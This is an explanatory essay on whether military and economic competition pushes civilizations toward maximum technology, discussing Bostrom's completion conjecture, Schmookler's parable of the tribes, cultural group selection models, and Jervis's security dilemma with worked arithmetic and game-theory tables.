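# Does competition drive civilizations toward maximum technology even if nobody wants it?

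## What does the argument claim?

Technological capability has grown over human history, slowly for most of it and quickly in the last few centuries. Many philosophers and futurists expect it to keep growing until civilization can do nearly everything that the laws of physics allow, and some expect the same of any advanced civilization elsewhere. The usual explanation is that better tools help people get whatever they want, so people keep looking for better tools. A rival explanation is that societies compete, and those that fall behind lose land, wealth or independence to those that do not. Capability therefore rises even among people who do not want it and would stop if they could. The two explanations fit much the same history but can lead to different predictions, especially about whether a civilization could decide that it has enough technology.

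The trend is easy to see in retrospect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, observes that each generation has started from a more advanced point than the one before, though whole regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods. In a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, listed some of the measures that have tended upward: the most energy a civilization can process, the height of its buildings, the durability of its materials, and the speed of its transport. For most of history, nobody could have pursued this trend as a goal because, as Bostrom points out, change came too slowly for anyone to notice. He quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found dreams of dynastic triumph and ruin in the records of the first stratified societies, but no sign that anyone expected material life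 to change.

Dafoe doubts that technological change is only the sum of individual wishes, such as each farmer's wish for a better plough, which can produce a trend without anyone seeing it. Some of the largest changes seem to have left people worse off. The median person's health and welfare, for example, probably fell in the long stretch between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Older scholars of technology, including Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, explained such changes by treating technology as a force with something like a will of its own. Their critics looked closely at particular inventions and found only people, with interests and ideas. Dafoe compares the dispute to one about tides. Someone who notices that the water level follows the Moon has found a real pattern, even if nobody can yet explain how the Moon moves water. Dafoe does propose a mechanism for the historical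 pattern. He told 80,000 Hours that technology opens a door, and it is "military–economic competition that forces us through."

### The completion conjecture

The claim depends heavily on what counts as technology. Bostrom uses the word very broadly, for all the information that helps people achieve their ends and that they can pass on through culture. This includes language, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running a meeting. Strictly speaking, a particular tractor is a physical object that embodies technology, while the technology itself is the information people need to build tractors. Ten years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explicitly included institutional designs and ideologies as well.

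This broad definition can make the argument circular. A society can beat its neighbours with a better tax system as easily as with a better cannon, so it seems right to count both. But if whatever helped the winner counts as capability, then "more capable societies win" is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. The claim has content only where someone can measure capability separately from victory, for example by energy use or the range of a gun. The broad definition also has the odd consequence that an institution that could stop competition between societies would itself be a technology.

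Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the best-known statement of where the trend leads. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that possible technologies could give them. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom also gives a weaker version, in which people obtain most of these capabilities in the long run if development continues on a broad front. He compares the possible capabilities to a large box of finite volume, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where people pour the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. This picture relies on the claim that people will eventually gain even the capabilities of neglected technologies, either by an indirect route or because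 general advances in instruments and understanding make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people work on it, or people might continue other research but never develop a technology that they could have. He argues elsewhere in the same paper that needing many hard steps would not block a technology permanently, since each step is feasible and the series only takes time. A permanent obstacle would have to be something like a system so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or assemble it from parts tested separately.

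The words "important basic" also narrow the claim. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short encyclopedia entry, omits them and covers all the capabilities that physics allows. That is a much stronger claim, and a single trivial gadget that nobody ever built would refute it.

The conjecture is also conditional on research continuing. Bostrom does not assert that it will, and the conjecture includes no reason why it should. Competition is one possible reason. If it works as proponents of the argument think, competition keeps research going among people who have tired of it and makes a feasible technology less likely to go undeveloped, because a rival may develop it. It cannot produce a technology that is too difficult for everyone.

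### Technological perfection and its limits

Bostrom calls the end state technological maturity, in which a civilization has capabilities close to the feasible maximum. Some writers also use maturity as a standard for how much of its potential a civilization has realised, though others object to that standard. Technological perfection, by contrast, is a goal that an agent pursues. At its simplest, it means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into outputs the agent values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) lists it among the goals that almost any intelligent agent would have reason to adopt as a means to whatever else it wants. The paper is mainly about artificial agents, but he applies the reasoning to humans as well.

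Bostrom qualifies this claim more than his readers sometimes do. An agent has to weigh the gains from a technology against the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and make it work with what the agent already uses. Whether a technology is better also depends on the agent judging it. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite handloom weavers, who expected the looms to make their skills worthless, may have had good reasons to oppose them. So technological perfection is a widely shared goal only if we consider a technology in a particular social setting and judge its benefits and drawbacks by a particular agent's final values.

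The argument is clearest for an agent with no rivals. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. This could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect any technology that made it better at shaping the world to its liking, probably including self-replicating spacecraft and very precise manufacturing.

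In a footnote he lists reasons a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology. Development might take too many resources for the expected return, especially if the singleton cares little about the distant future. Its final values might rule out a certain line of research. If it is unsure of its own stability, it might avoid technologies that would help rebels or make a collapse of its rule more destructive. It might also be bound by an earlier commitment. He adds that some present reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton.

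Bostrom makes that last remark in passing, but it is close to the whole rival argument. If a reason for building things disappears once there is only one agent, then it came from the presence of several agents, not from anyone's final goals. Bostrom concedes that other powerful agents complicate his account in ways nobody yet fully understands.

Even a singleton with modest aims might go a long way toward maximum technology. Bostrom argues that an agent that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather distant resources, for computing power and defence, if gathering them took little effort. But the singleton's own values would determine how far it went. It could stop if it weighed everything up and found that it had enough, whereas a crowd of rivals with exactly the same values could not, if the argument from competition is right.

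### The argument from competition

The argument also depends on the ideas of selection and collective action problems. Selection is the process by which variants that persist, spread or get copied more become a larger share of a population, whether or not anyone intends it. In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, given what the others do, and all of them end up with something they would have agreed to avoid. The writer Andrew Bard Schmookler combined the two ideas in a parable about neighbouring tribes, in which one aggressive tribe is enough to make power spread to all.

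In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes compromises that leave everybody a little dissatisfied and competition that someone set up on purpose, like a market or an election. It also doesn't cover every disaster that better cooperation might have prevented. Assadi concedes that most extinction risks involve some collective action problem, but reserves the term for cases in which people survive and uncontrolled competition continues.

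Drawing on Dafoe and Assadi, one can set out the argument like this:

1. Societies differ in technological capability.
2. Capability affects whether a society survives, how far it spreads, or what it can get from others by bargaining.
3. Societies keep the differences that give them an advantage, or other societies copy them.
4. No one is able to halt the contest.
5. Therefore capability rises over time, whatever the members of these societies value.

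It is unclear whether societies differ along a single scale, so that one can be ahead of another, and the historical record is the place to look for an answer. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects surprising cases of technological divergence among premodern societies, suggests that the viable branches of technology are broader and more numerous than people tend to assume. If so, two societies may be good at different things, and competition need not push them in the same direction.

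The link between capability and survival has better support. European inventions for crossing oceans and projecting force were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, as Bostrom notes in his 2019 paper, and superior technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* to displace the Neanderthals. He adds that no human civilization seems to have been destroyed by its own inventions, only by those of others. The pressure can also work through fear, before anyone is conquered. *Technological Change and the International System* says that states get most of their technology from abroad, and argues that competition among them makes leaders more willing to speed up its adoption because they want to avoid becoming vulnerable. There is no comparable history for space, so the link there depends on whether faster colonizers would end up with most of the territory, which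 the economist Robin Hanson has tried to model.

Some evidence, including examples from Assadi, points the other way. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make them more competitive. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi suspects that such cases reflect unusual times. People today live far above subsistence, so they can spend the surplus on things that do not help them compete. Technology also changes so fast that a practice suited to one level of it has no time to spread before the next level arrives. If growth eventually slows, both conditions could disappear. This argument is reasonable, but it implies that the best-documented period of history is a poor guide to how strong selection is.

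The premise about retained differences covers both keeping and copying, which are different processes. As Dafoe describes it, other groups either adopt the advantageous technology or lose their resources to the group that did. A society's values may disappear with it, but if the society instead copies a rival, its members may keep their values for a while and still acquire the rival's machines, or they may come to value what the machines require. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain how selection can favour a capability that nobody values, and whether it changes people's values in the process.

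Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone can halt the contest. Bostrom calls the world's present state the semi-anarchic default condition. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and actors have a wide range of motives, many of them selfish. Giving up technological development under these conditions looks very hard. Bostrom argues in the 2009 paper that enough people would first have to want to give it up, even though the process looks inexorable. They would then have to stop every country and underground movement from continuing it, for tens of thousands of years. They would also have to do this without mind control or total surveillance, which might transform human life as much as the technology they had given up.

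But "very hard" is weaker than the argument requires. Assadi describes three things that could in principle stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination between many actors, or a defensive advantage so large that a society can ignore its rivals. Bostrom, the philosopher most closely associated with the completion conjecture, writes in *What is a Singleton?* that life originating on Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton, which could end both arms races and undesirable evolution. His *The Future of Human Evolution* argues that if evolution left to itself leads to disaster, a singleton is the only way to avoid it. The premise therefore depends on why states and firms race when all would rather not, and on whether they can stop.

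### Rising, reaching the maximum, and being good

Writers often conflate three claims: that capability rises, that it reaches its maximum, and that the result is good. The premises above support only the first, and only for capabilities that matter in the competition.

Competition leads to maximum technology, rather than just more technology, only if it continues until nobody has anything left to gain and rewards more or less every important capability, including those that win neither wars nor markets. Sand poured into one corner of Bostrom's box may eventually spread to the others, because weapons research yields better instruments, which help other fields too. Or it may stay in that corner, so that only weapons advance. The contest could also end early, because an arms race might lead to a war that destroys the competitors, or one of them might win outright and become a singleton. All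 the reasons for a singleton to leave technologies undeveloped would then apply again.

Whether the result is good is a separate question. Bostrom prefers "technological development" to "progress" for this reason, and adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in any particular way, or at all. Assadi likewise defines an evolutionary future without judging its value. Such a future might be worth choosing even though nobody chose it, or it might resemble early farming, which fed more people per acre but left them more malnourished and diseased. Stopping would not necessarily be better. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that some future invention will devastate civilization by default, but he holds that a complete and permanent halt to invention would itself be an existential catastrophe.

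Even if people were certain to develop every technology they can, their choices would still matter, because they could affect the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom argues that the order makes a difference because a protective technology does most good when it arrives before the danger. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gave the example of the seatbelt, which people could in principle have invented before the car. He thinks such opportunities are hard to use, because someone has to spot two workable paths and then foresee where each leads.

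## How can selection favour capability that nobody values?

Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, uses the evolution of moths to explain how societies could grow steadily more powerful while most of their members cared about other things. When coal dust began to coat Britain, predators found pale moths more easily than dark ones, and over many generations a white species turned dark, though no moth wanted to be dark. Schmookler is arguing against what he calls the commonsense theory of social evolution, in which people choose from a growing stock of cultural possibilities and keep whatever best meets their needs.

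### One aggressive neighbour

Schmookler defines power as the capacity to achieve one's will against the will of another. He thinks the struggle for it became unavoidable only with farming. The local supply of wild food limited the size of hunter-gatherer bands, but farming societies could keep expanding until they ran into one another. There was no higher authority to decide who should have the land.

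In the parable, several tribes live within reach of one another, and all but one choose peace. The other wants to expand, so it destroys one neighbour and takes its land, then conquers another and remakes it to serve its own purposes. A third tribe flees to a remote, poorer place, and the aggressor absorbs its territory. A fourth defends itself successfully, but only by adopting the weapons or organization that made the aggressor dangerous. In each case, more land and more people end up under the ways of power. The tribes can have peace only if all of them choose it, because "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power."

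Invaders are most likely to destroy a culture when they are far more powerful and want the land but have no use for the people on it, as in much of North America and Australia. The culture then disappears along with most of its people.

Conquest changes some surviving societies much more than others. In the hills of Ceylon, the British cleared the forest, set up English-owned estates and brought in Tamil labourers from India within about a century. The Spanish in Peru left much of village life as it had been under the Incas. Schmookler attributes the difference mainly to the gap in capability between conqueror and conquered. A ruler with no better way of using the land takes a share of what it produces and leaves the society largely as it was, whereas one who knows a much more productive system has a practical reason to impose it. Rome, similarly, changed France and Spain most, and had less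 effect on the Middle East, which already had comparable organization and technology. If he is right, conquest transforms the loser most when a large difference in capability decided the war.

A tribe that withdraws keeps its way of life only until better transport, or some new use for the land, brings a stronger society to its refuge. A dense farming population cannot flee into the jungle at all. A society that imitates its stronger rivals stays independent but changes in the process. Schmookler's main example is Japan, whose leaders watched European powers divide up the rest of Asia and industrialized to avoid the same fate. He also quotes the historian C. N. Parkinson, who described France as becoming a nation state out of fear of England, Germany out of fear of France, and Italy out of fear of Austria.

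Conquest may leave people with their old values but no say in anything, and imitators may still dislike what they copied. But values can also shift gradually. Schmookler thinks that conquered peoples tend to admire the power that humiliated them, and that in the long run selection favours societies that want power beyond any material need. The comparison with moths then no longer holds, because people do want the capability. A survey would seem to confirm the commonsense theory, even though competition had produced those desires.

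Schmookler sees no end point to this process, since people can always invent something further. He remarks that the power of ancient Rome could not survive today even in one of the world's weaker regions. He expects the same process wherever else in the universe a creature develops culture and breaks free of its biological limits, unless the terrain keeps its societies apart. He doesn't consider whether physics might impose a ceiling, so his argument supports a continuing rise more strongly than arrival at a maximum.

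The Mongol conquests of China are an awkward case for Schmookler's theory. Nomads defeated a richer and more sophisticated civilization, then adopted Chinese ways of government instead of spreading their own. Schmookler replies that the Mongols were as advanced as anyone in warfare and won when China was divided. He adds that they had no system that could get more out of the country than the Chinese already did, so they had to keep Chinese society running to profit from the conquest. This is plausible as history, but it weakens the theory. If power means cavalry when the nomads win, administration when China absorbs them, and latent strength when the stronger society loses, then almost any outcome fits. The theory explains the long run better, because the great nomadic conquests ended for good once settled societies had artillery.

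He also concedes that selection for power is only one force among several, since antibiotics, silk and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them. He accepts, too, that showing a change made societies more powerful does not prove that selection for power caused it, because many of the same changes also help people with goals unrelated to competition.

### Winning without a war

Selection can work with no fighting at all. Suppose that two types of society exist, that one grows by 2% a year and the other by 1%, and that the faster type starts with 1% of the total. The ratio of faster to slower is then 1 to 99. Each year it rises by a factor of 1.02/1.01, or slightly less than 1%. To reach 99 to 1 it has to rise by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801, so the number of years *t* satisfies

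(1.02/1.01)^*t* = 9,801, which gives *t* = ln 9,801 / ln(1.02/1.01) ≈ 933.

Nobody has to aim for this result or even notice it happening. The faster type has 2.6% of the total after a hundred years and 6.8% after two hundred, and it matches the slower type only after about 466. A smaller advantage has the same effect more slowly. Growth of 1.1% against 1% would take about 9,300 years.

In this example, the slower society grows more than ten-thousandfold, and its members may be content throughout. Its share falls, but that matters to them only if something depends on share, such as the outcome of a later war. The faster society would grow about a hundred-millionfold, which no population on Earth could do. Once there is no room left, a society can expand only by taking land or resources that another uses, so it displaces the other society rather than just outgrowing it.

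The example also assumes that nobody switches between the two ways of life. If 1% of the faster society's members adopted the slower way of life each year, the faster society's growth would drop to 0.98% (1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098), and its share would never rise above the original 1%. Switching in the other direction matters just as much. If both groups grew at the same rate, but 1% of those still living the old way adopted the new one each year, the new way would go from 1% to 99% in about 457 years, half the time that the growth advantage needed.

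### Why selection among groups is difficult

Selection on societies therefore needs differences that last long enough to affect which ones succeed. How a trait spreads depends partly on whether outsiders can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with gangs of lobstermen, who can see the radio antennas on another gang's boats and copy them. They can't see another gang's effective bookkeeping system, so it may spread only because gangs without one tend to fail. Something similar is probably true of states, since rivals can inspect a captured gun more easily than a tax office.

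Even when all these conditions hold, selection among groups faces an obstacle that selection among individuals does not. Groups with more cooperators do better than groups with fewer, but within each group, the people who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it do best (Smith 2020, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*).

Suppose two villages have 100 people each, and 80 contribute to the common defence in the first but only 20 in the second. Everyone does better in the well-defended village, but contributing takes effort, so contributors there increase by 10% in a generation and shirkers by 12%. In the badly defended village, contributors increase by 1% and shirkers by 3%. The contributors' share falls within each village but rises from 50% to 50.8% across the two together, because the village where most of them live grew faster. If people instead moved between the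 villages until each had 50 contributors, shirkers would still outgrow contributors in both, but neither village would grow faster than the other, so contribution would gradually die out.

Researchers measure the scope for group selection with a statistic called F_ST, the fraction of the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0.36 for the villages before anyone moves and zero afterwards. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework to the adoption of sustainable management* reports F_ST for 44 farming practices among wine growers in three regions of California. Ordinary migration tends to wipe out genetic differences between groups, which is why Smith considers it unlikely that genetic group selection played a major part in human evolution. Cultural differences may survive migration better, because newcomers can conform to local habits and locals can punish those who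 don't.

This difficulty affects some technologies more than others. A better plough benefits the farmer who uses it, so it can spread within a society without competition between societies. A standing army or widely shared research benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. The argument from competition depends most on group selection for these collective burdens, which are also what people are most likely to accept without wanting.

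*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, by Markov and Markov, uses computer models of competing tribes. The results suggest that competition between groups can spread practices that benefit the group and remove parasitic ones. Selection among individuals could do almost none of this. Group competition also made culture less diverse, a possible drawback because it leaves less variation for selection to act on.

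*Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* describes another simulation, in which cultural diversity fell and cumulative change slowed when small local groups died out often. The model covers only traits that give no advantage, so it doesn't contradict the case for selection. But when a group dies out, whatever it had learned is lost too, so competition that destroys too many groups might hold capability back. The paper suggests that Middle Palaeolithic toolkits may have changed so little because the groups that made them were fragile, rather than because their makers lacked the capacity to innovate.

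### Which way does competition push?

Dafoe, whose 80,000 Hours interview is the source of the image of competition forcing people through an open door, proposed a theory in 2015 that could explain why competing societies would move in the same direction. The theory, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, holds that economic and military competition confines technologies and the institutions around them to determinate paths of development.

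Dafoe offers this as a foundation for technological determinism, a label that scholars have mostly used to dismiss one another's claims. He thinks it is more useful as a name for a family of claims that put more weight than usual on technology's tendency to develop autonomously or to shape society. Either tendency can occur without the other. Inventions might follow one another in an order that nobody chose and still leave people free to organize their lives as they like, or people might freely choose a technology that then rearranges their society.

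Dafoe argues that determinists and their constructivist critics, who trace each invention to particular people and interests, can both be right under different conditions, especially at different scales of analysis. Which rifle an army buys may depend on the tastes of a few officials and the lobbying of a few firms. Those officials and firms are much less likely to determine whether every surviving army has rifles a generation later. Scale matters in the growth example too, because someone who studied any single decade would find only local causes.

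Military–economic adaptationism is a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which Dafoe thinks can also include constructivist theories. Consumer taste, religious law or a ministry's rules can all determine which designs survive, and technology can develop in many directions where these matter most. If armies and trade matter most, a society can still refuse the rifle, but it probably cannot then remain independent if its neighbours have it. The theory therefore implies that isolated or well-protected societies should be freer to choose which technologies they adopt.

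In *Do Machines Make History?*, Robert Heilbroner (1967) gave an earlier and quite different reason to expect a common direction. He argued that the technology of production advances along a single path, so the steam mill has to come after the hand mill, the hydroelectric plant after the steam mill, and nuclear power after electricity. As evidence, he noted that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that most advances are small steps beyond what already existed (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that scientists can say in general terms what will be possible decades ahead.

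Heilbroner also gives two reasons why technologies should appear in a fixed order. People can hardly build what nobody yet understands, and they also need the skills and industries to build it. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had to fit a piston closely inside a large iron cylinder, and industrial steam power needed a whole metalworking trade. Heilbroner calls his evidence suggestive rather than a proof, and he is aware that it is easy to look back at what happened and conclude that it had to happen.

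Heilbroner describes the order in which technologies develop, but that order does not explain why societies advance. He grants that some have taken no interest in advancing, and he sets the technology of war aside at the start. In his account, capitalism and later organized science drove the advance, mostly in the West since 1700. Dafoe's mechanism, competition, could have driven societies to advance long before that, though it does not determine what they will discover. The two accounts fit together fairly well. Knowledge and skill limit the next step, and competition makes it likely that somebody takes it and that others have to follow. Neither account rules out the many viable branches that *No True Scotland* describes.

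One of Heilbroner's examples counts against a strong version of the competition theory. Interchangeable parts were invented in France and then independently in England, but failed in both countries for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where labour was expensive and the government supported them. France and England had plenty of rivals, but this did not make either country keep a technique with obvious military use.

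### When a few people impose it on the rest

Most models of cultural evolution assume that people freely choose whom to copy, and that they copy what looks useful, what most others do, or what successful people do. Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, argues that these models leave out force, which takes away the option to refuse, and authority, which people obey because they accept a leader's right to command. Neither is just a form of prestige. Men who shaved their heads because Michael Jordan did were copying him, but most of the Jews who converted to Catholicism in Spain in 1492 were not copying Isabella and Ferdinand. The monarchs had ordered them to convert, leave or die, and more than two-thirds of those who had not already converted became Catholic, at least nominally. Two people changed the religious makeup of a country, which nobody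 could have predicted from its inhabitants' habits of imitation.

It is easy to exaggerate how often this happens. A common example is the 1555 rule that let German princes impose their own religion on their subjects. Cofnas accepts the philosopher Tim Lewens's point that the princes tended to impose whatever faith already prevailed. Cofnas also thinks the ordinary models work where people are largely free to choose, as with family size in modern Western countries.

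In Schmookler's account, when a technology spreads although nobody seems to want it, often the person in charge does want it. He quotes the Shah of Iran, who told *Newsweek* in 1978 that a third-class country would be crushed and that the whole people must therefore produce and give of themselves. As Schmookler observes, the Shah learned too late that his subjects did not all share his passion for modernization. Powerful people do make choices in such cases, but Schmookler argues that selection has already determined who gets to choose, because rulers who neglect power tend to lose their position to rulers who don't.

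Force can also restrain ambition. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that men in nomadic foraging bands join together to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. Drawing on this work, Cofnas thinks that such coalitions deliberately shaped moral norms for the common good. If so, blind selection has shaped human institutions less than many theorists suppose.

Cofnas makes the same point about an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Anonymous players had to choose, separately, between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Most started in the group without punishment and switched only after freeloading had ruined it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich interpreted this as a small-scale example of cultural group selection. Cofnas objects that the players were not allowed to talk. When Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues let players talk before a similar game, the players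 quickly agreed on a strategy and on penalties for breaking it.

### Do societies die often enough?

An obvious objection is that societies make poor units of selection. Moths are numerous, separate and short-lived, whereas there are only about two hundred states today. Their people constantly trade, intermarry and borrow from each other, and hardly any states disappear in a given decade.

Small societies often die out. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites an estimate by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), from *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, that about 10% of clans among New Guinea horticulturalists died out every 25 years. If that rate held steady, half of any set of clans would be gone in about 165 years, and fewer than 2% would last a thousand. But a clan's members often survive its end. After a defeat they may quickly join the winners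 through marriage, migration or coercion, and they presumably bring some of their habits with them.

The point about blending is stronger. Santana, Patel, Chang and colleagues (2016) argue in a commentary on religious syncretism that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, and that group selection may not explain which ones. This is a serious problem for the view that whole cultures replace one another, but less serious for an argument about technology, which requires only that rifles spread, not their makers' religion. Selective adoption does weaken the further claim that people's values will change to match their machines.

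Selection is erratic when few societies compete. With a few dozen serious competitors, one bad ruler or one lucky battle can decide which way of life prevails over a continent, as Schmookler acknowledges. Selection can still produce a trend, but only over long periods and with large reversals.

Copying has therefore probably done more than extinction to spread technology among large societies. It still counts as selection in the broad sense, but people, unlike moths, decide to copy. Smith concludes that, where they can, people evaluate and redesign norms and institutions for self-interested reasons rather than adopting them unquestioningly. Japan's leaders presumably wanted independence and took up industry to keep it. That is close to Bostrom's picture of technology as a means to whatever an agent finally wants, except that Japan's leaders would have lost this reason to industrialize if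 the gunboats had disappeared. In cases like this, it would be more accurate to say that few people would want the technology if their rivals didn't have it than to say that nobody wants it.

Copying a technology out of fear can leave the same evidence as copying it out of admiration. A country may have built railways to move troops, for example, or because its people wanted to travel. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* suggests one way to distinguish the two motives. Groups can replace one another by growing faster, by being copied more or by winning direct contests, and only direct contests should make people behave differently when a rival is present. One test is therefore whether societies exposed to rivals adopt new technology sooner than sheltered ones with similar tastes and incomes. Fear also works much faster than differences in growth, within a lifetime instead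 of over centuries. Even a state that arms only for its own safety can frighten its neighbours into arming.

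## Why do states and firms race when all would rather not?

Governments can rarely be sure why a neighbour is arming, and even when they are, the neighbour's reasons may change. The political scientist John Herz named the resulting problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When neighbouring groups have no authority above them, each has to worry about attack, so it gathers power. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst and gather power too. None feels entirely safe, so the competition continues. Selection depends on losers being eliminated, which seldom happens to large states, but this process requires only that people anticipate threats and worry about them.

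Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany intended to use its fleet against Britain, but points out that Britain's navy already threatened German trade and colonies, whether or not Britain meant it to.

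### Two kinds of race

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, applies this reasoning to railways. Britain and Russia could each build a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but Britain would still be much better off than if only Russia had a railway. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentions that neither side might build.

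The kind of contest this was depends on where the missing option, having the only railway, ranks. Britain would presumably have preferred no railways to two, since two would cost money and change nothing. It is less clear whether it would have preferred no railways to having the only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a railway costs 2 and the only side without one loses 5. If having the only railway is worth 5, the sole builder comes out 3 ahead. Each cell gives Britain's result first and then Russia's.

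| | Russia refrains | Russia builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **Britain builds** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If Russia refrains, Britain gets 3 by building and 0 by refraining. If Russia builds, Britain gets −2 by building and −5 by refraining. Building is better for Britain either way, and Russia faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and get −2 each when they could have had 0 each by refraining.

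Now suppose that being the only side with a railway is worth just 1, which doesn't cover the cost of building it.

| | Russia refrains | Russia builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain refrains** | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| **Britain builds** | −1, −5 | −2, −2 |

Britain now does best by doing whatever Russia does. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Jervis calls it the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

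The outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other. If Britain thinks Russia will refrain with probability *p*, refraining gives Britain −5(1 − *p*) on average and building gives *p* − 2, so refraining is better only if *p* is above 75%. If the payoff for being the only side without a railway were −3 instead of −5, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were −10, the threshold would be about 89%. A vulnerable state may therefore join a race even when it thinks its rival is probably peaceful. Jervis describes a dispute of this kind over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

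In both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would rather have no race than a race, so we can't tell from people's regret about a race which game they are in. In an assurance game, good evidence that the other side is holding back can be enough to end the race, and inspections may provide it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side that sees the other holding back still does better by building, so restraint requires some penalty for building.

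Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose the two sides face the choice in the first table again and again, and each responds to the other's building by building in every later round. A side that builds first gains 3 once but loses 2 in every later round, so restraint is the better choice if each side values the next round at least 60% as much as the present one. This fails if one side expects a new technology to settle the contest immediately, because there would be no later rounds.

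### When defence is cheap

Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

The advantage affects how an arms race develops. Suppose a state spends $100 million on forces that could attack its neighbour. If each state can always offset a new threat by spending half as much, the neighbour replies with $50 million, the first state with $25 million, and so on, until the additions total about $200 million. If it takes $1.20 to offset each dollar, the replies grow to $120 million, then $144 million, and continue until one state runs out of money. So fear alone need not drive military capability to a maximum.

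Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than which one actually does. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage on land, but most European leaders had expected a quick, cheap and decisive war like Bismarck's. They armed heavily, secured allies in advance, and thought that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable lead. Jervis thinks that if the powers had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. At sea, everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications favoured the defender, and each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself.

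Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to dominate again, and they reacted less sharply to German rearmament. Germany was not content with the status quo, so it looked for ways around a defensive stalemate and developed Blitzkrieg tactics. The security dilemma explains why states that are content with the status quo may still arm against each other. But those states can also be threatened by one that does want to expand, like the aggressive tribe in Schmookler's parable.

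Nuclear missiles illustrate the second condition. Land-based missiles can destroy cities in retaliation, but they can also destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so each side has to watch how many the other builds. Submarine-launched missiles are of little use against other submarines, which are very hard to find. Jervis argues that if both sides rely on submarine-launched missiles, neither has to respond when the other builds more.

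A state that wants to keep its submarines safe has reason to study how to hunt them, if only to learn what its rival might be able to do. Research can therefore continue even if both sides would prefer that nobody had the resulting weapon. The completion conjecture depends on continued research, so this kind of fear supports it more directly than a growing stockpile of missiles does.

Jervis thinks that defence has had the advantage in most periods of history, but that states could not easily tell defensive forces from offensive ones because fortifications usually came with armies that could also attack. If so, the dilemma has usually been real but moderate. Europe before 1914 came close to the worst combination, in which leaders believed that attack had the advantage and saw little difference between the two kinds of forces.

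### States that copy each other

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that competition makes states alike. States, including those with revolutionary governments, copy their rivals' military practices and doctrines even when these conflict with their own ideals. Their conduct becomes more similar than their cultures or forms of government.

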